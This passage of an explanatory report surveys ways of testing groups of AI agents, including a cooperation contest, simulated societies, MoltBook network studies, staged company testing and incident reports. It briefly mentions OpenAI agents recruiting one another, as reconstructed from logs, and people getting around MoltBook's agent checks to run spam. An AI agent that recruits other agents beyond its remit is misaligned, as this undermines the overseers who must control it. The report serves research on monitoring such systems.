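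The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly did better than a simple "rational" baseline agent. Scores were lower in situations that called for persuasion or for following conventions. Several contestants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios. These agents may have overfit, learning the details of their practice cases instead of a general skill. The drop doesn't show how much the unfamiliar partners mattered, because the situations changed too.

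All the agents ran on Gemma 2, an old, small model, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful for testing whether one kind of agent can deal with unfamiliar agents. But each game has a fixed set of agents, so it can't show selection, and 14 test scenarios are a tiny sample of the interactions in a large economy.

### Simulated societies and human concepts

The contest used Concordia, an environment in which agents describe in words what they want to do and a "game master" decides what happens. Agents can therefore do things that the tester didn't list, unlike in a test where they choose between two moves. But a language model partly invents the simulated world. If a village breaks its treaty, the consequences depend on what the model generates as a plausible outcome. The contest's designers also decided beforehand which behaviour counted as cooperative,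 so a surprising new behaviour might appear in the transcripts without affecting the score.

Believable behavior in a simulated society is weak evidence that agents will behave like people, or that deployed agents will behave like simulated ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers placed 25 language-model characters in a virtual sandbox, and the characters behaved in socially believable ways (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). But language models are trained on many descriptions of friendships, elections and religions, so they can imitate these without any of the needs that produce them in human societies.

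Studies of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, show how hard it is to apply human concepts to them. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced their communities' norms. *Form Without Function* (2026) instead found that votes carried little information and that agents rarely argued or returned one another's attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the network is a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour or whether agents have a social life that looks very different from ours.

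Some of this disagreement may be about words. If every post in a community follows the same template, we could call that a norm, but the agents might produce the template anywhere. Changing the conditions is more informative than deciding whether the agents have norms or a society. When MoltBook's instructions to agents changed, the amount of posting and spam changed too, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not. *Form Without Function* attributes the posting and spam to the instructions, and the tone and vocabulary to the underlying models.

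### Testing the assembled system in stages

A company that controls all its agents can test the actual system instead of an imitation of society. In its 2025 guide for such companies, the Gradient Institute recommends four stages, each of which exposes the company to more possible harm:

1. Run simplified scenarios to get early clues about how the agents interact.
2. Test the agents under realistic constraints in a fully isolated sandbox.
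3. Run a small pilot in the real world, with extra safeguards and human supervision.
4. Deploy the full system and monitor it for both known and unknown failures.

If one stage's results conflict with those of an earlier stage, the company should find out why before going further. It should also repeat each simulation, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The simulated agents must have the same prompts and tools as the deployed ones, since a new tool or a reworded prompt can change how the group behaves. Even the pilot can give misleading results, because close human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear later, when supervision is lighter.

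The guide is mainly about validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to and supports the conclusions people draw from it. It distinguishes five kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | Question for the tester | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | A coordination test never puts the agents under time pressure |
| Criterion | Do the results predict a known outcome? | Progress on basic coding tasks doesn't predict success on harder ones |
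| Construct | Does the test measure the right thing? | The tester counts messages of agreement and calls the total coordination |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | An agent is greedy in a simple game but not in a real negotiation |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | A company deploys its agents because the test missed a serious failure |

External validity is the hardest kind of validity to establish for groups of agents. Simulations often run for a short time, offer only a few tools and give agents tidier information than they would get in practice. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because a detailed simulation may resemble companies in general but still be very difficult to match to a particular one.

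The Gradient Institute suggests a safety factor to allow for this gap. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the company chooses a factor of five, it should plan for a failure rate of 10%. The factor should be larger for complex settings, but choosing it is a matter of judgement.

The calculation is no use when a simulation produces no failures, because five times zero is zero. A more cautious company could multiply the highest failure rate that its runs haven't ruled out. After 299 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, so a factor of five gives 5%. If the simulation leaves out the cause of a failure, such as dozens of rival agents that arrive six months later, no factor can correct for it. The guide covers only systems that one organisation controls, and advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence.

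### Watching MoltBook

A live population of agents includes the owners, accidents and model changes that simulations usually omit. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly five months of MoltBook posts and comments to study whether agents become more repetitive. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between texts. The distance is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for unrelated posts by two Reddit users.

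Texts that a typical MoltBook agent wrote in the same week were 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for a typical Reddit user. The distance between an agent's texts also fell by about 0.013 a week over its first four weeks, while the distance for Reddit users didn't fall. Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, although the evidence for this is weaker.

Lai and colleagues compared each agent with its own earlier output, so the narrowing doesn't come from agents with more varied output leaving the network. In the Price equation, it would belong to the transmission term, not the selection term. Its cause is unclear because the agents were reading one another's posts, the models behind them could change, and 50 of the 53 owners who answered a survey had adjusted their agents' set-up.

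There may also be selection on MoltBook, since accounts come and go quickly. Li identified 629 accounts that seemed to run automatically in the network's first days, and 474 of them posted nothing during the days he later added to the study. To show selection, an observer would need to know whether accounts with a particular trait lasted longer, and which new accounts copied the configurations of old ones. A record of posts alone doesn't show which configurations were copied.

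### Agents or people?

Observers of MoltBook often can't be sure they are watching agents. People write the files that define each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), some got around the checks on agents to run large spam campaigns. An early security hole also let people post directly as any agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless treats the network as having no human users.

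Li tried to separate agents from people by the timing of their posts. Many MoltBook agents wake on a schedule, for example every four hours, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

He classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as influenced by people, and the rest were in between.

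These percentages are less reliable than they look. The classification didn't match what the accounts wrote about or who owned them, so Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown to confirm it, but he contradicts himself about what happened afterward. He says that human-influenced accounts returned first, and that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. He also says that automatic agents resumed posting before their owners became involved again.

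An outage can also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of zero. If a shutdown adds one gap of 48 hours to 19 gaps of four hours, its CoV rises to more than 1.5. The method would then class an automatic agent as human-influenced, unless the analyst excluded that gap.

Li's evidence still casts doubt on the most famous stories about MoltBook. He traced six widely reported phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, to the first accounts that posted about them. Three began with irregular accounts, and none began with a clearly autonomous one. Before treating the religion as a sign of collective agency, a researcher would have to rule out that a person started it as a joke.

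Averages can also mislead. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in part of Li's data, almost all of them on a single day. The network's own checks can fail to recognize an AI. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account that the network briefly suspended for failing a test meant to prove it was an AI, even though the account sometimes posted comments less than a second apart.

Knowing that an account is an agent doesn't reveal which model it runs on. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) examined a table of 171,700 accounts in which the field for the agent's software was always empty. Of 230 accounts with a profile text, only eight named a model. If thousands of agents agree, an observer therefore can't tell whether they influenced one another or were copies of one model that would have agreed anyway. Nor can the observer measure how varied the population is, which affects how likely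 it is to fail all at once. The 2026 framework for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

Researchers already have a lot of data. The public archive behind *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) covers 100 days and contains about 3.1 million posts from a network of 179,062 agents. But a much smaller dataset that recorded each agent's owner, model and configuration might be more useful for studying these risks.

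### Activity records and incident reports

Companies can record much more about their own agents than outsiders can see on MoltBook, including tool use, private messages, memory and written reasoning. The METR and Redwood investigators used such records to reconstruct how the OpenAI agents recruited one another. If a company logged each copy and removal, it could also apply the Price equation. Written reasoning, such as that in the OpenAI case, is weaker evidence than a log of actions.

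Incident reports cover systems that weren't assembled for a test. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which programs gathering training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some of them offline. The case shows that AI systems can exhaust a shared resource without anyone intending it, but reporting is too uneven to establish how often this happens. Incident reports are also poorly suited to studying slow selection, which may never produce a distinct event that someone would report.

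### What each proxy can detect

The table compares these proxies with the ones from earlier sections. None of them tests a large economy of different agents as a whole.

| Proxy | Collective agency | Selection | Failure of a large mixed economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy between agents' actions | Partly: coordination, but not a goal | No | No |
| Predicting a group's response to changes by treating it as one agent | Yes, for a goal that the tester proposes | No | No |
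| Comparing a group with its best member | Partly: a new ability, but not a goal | No | No |
| Evolution experiments | No | Yes, under artificial conditions | No |
| Price equation applied to company records | No | Yes, for past changes in a trait the company measured | No |
| Experimental markets | Partly: sellers that behave like one firm | No | Partly: markets that are small, uniform or short-lived |
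| Strategies written in advance, as in Willis and colleagues | No | Partly: among the models and attitudes on the list | Partly: effects of group size in simple games |
| Unfamiliar partners | No | No | Partly: how one kind of agent copes with strangers |
| Staged testing of a company's system | Partly: goals that the tester looks for | Partly: if monitoring covers copying and removal | No: one organisation controls every agent |
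| Observation of MoltBook | Partly: patterns whose source is uncertain | Partly: drift and turnover, but not copying | Partly: the spread of content on one network |
| Logs and transcripts | Partly: messages and stated reasons | Yes, if they record copying and removal | Partly: only for owners who share them |
| Incident reports | Partly: after a visible incident | No | Partly: failures that have already happened |
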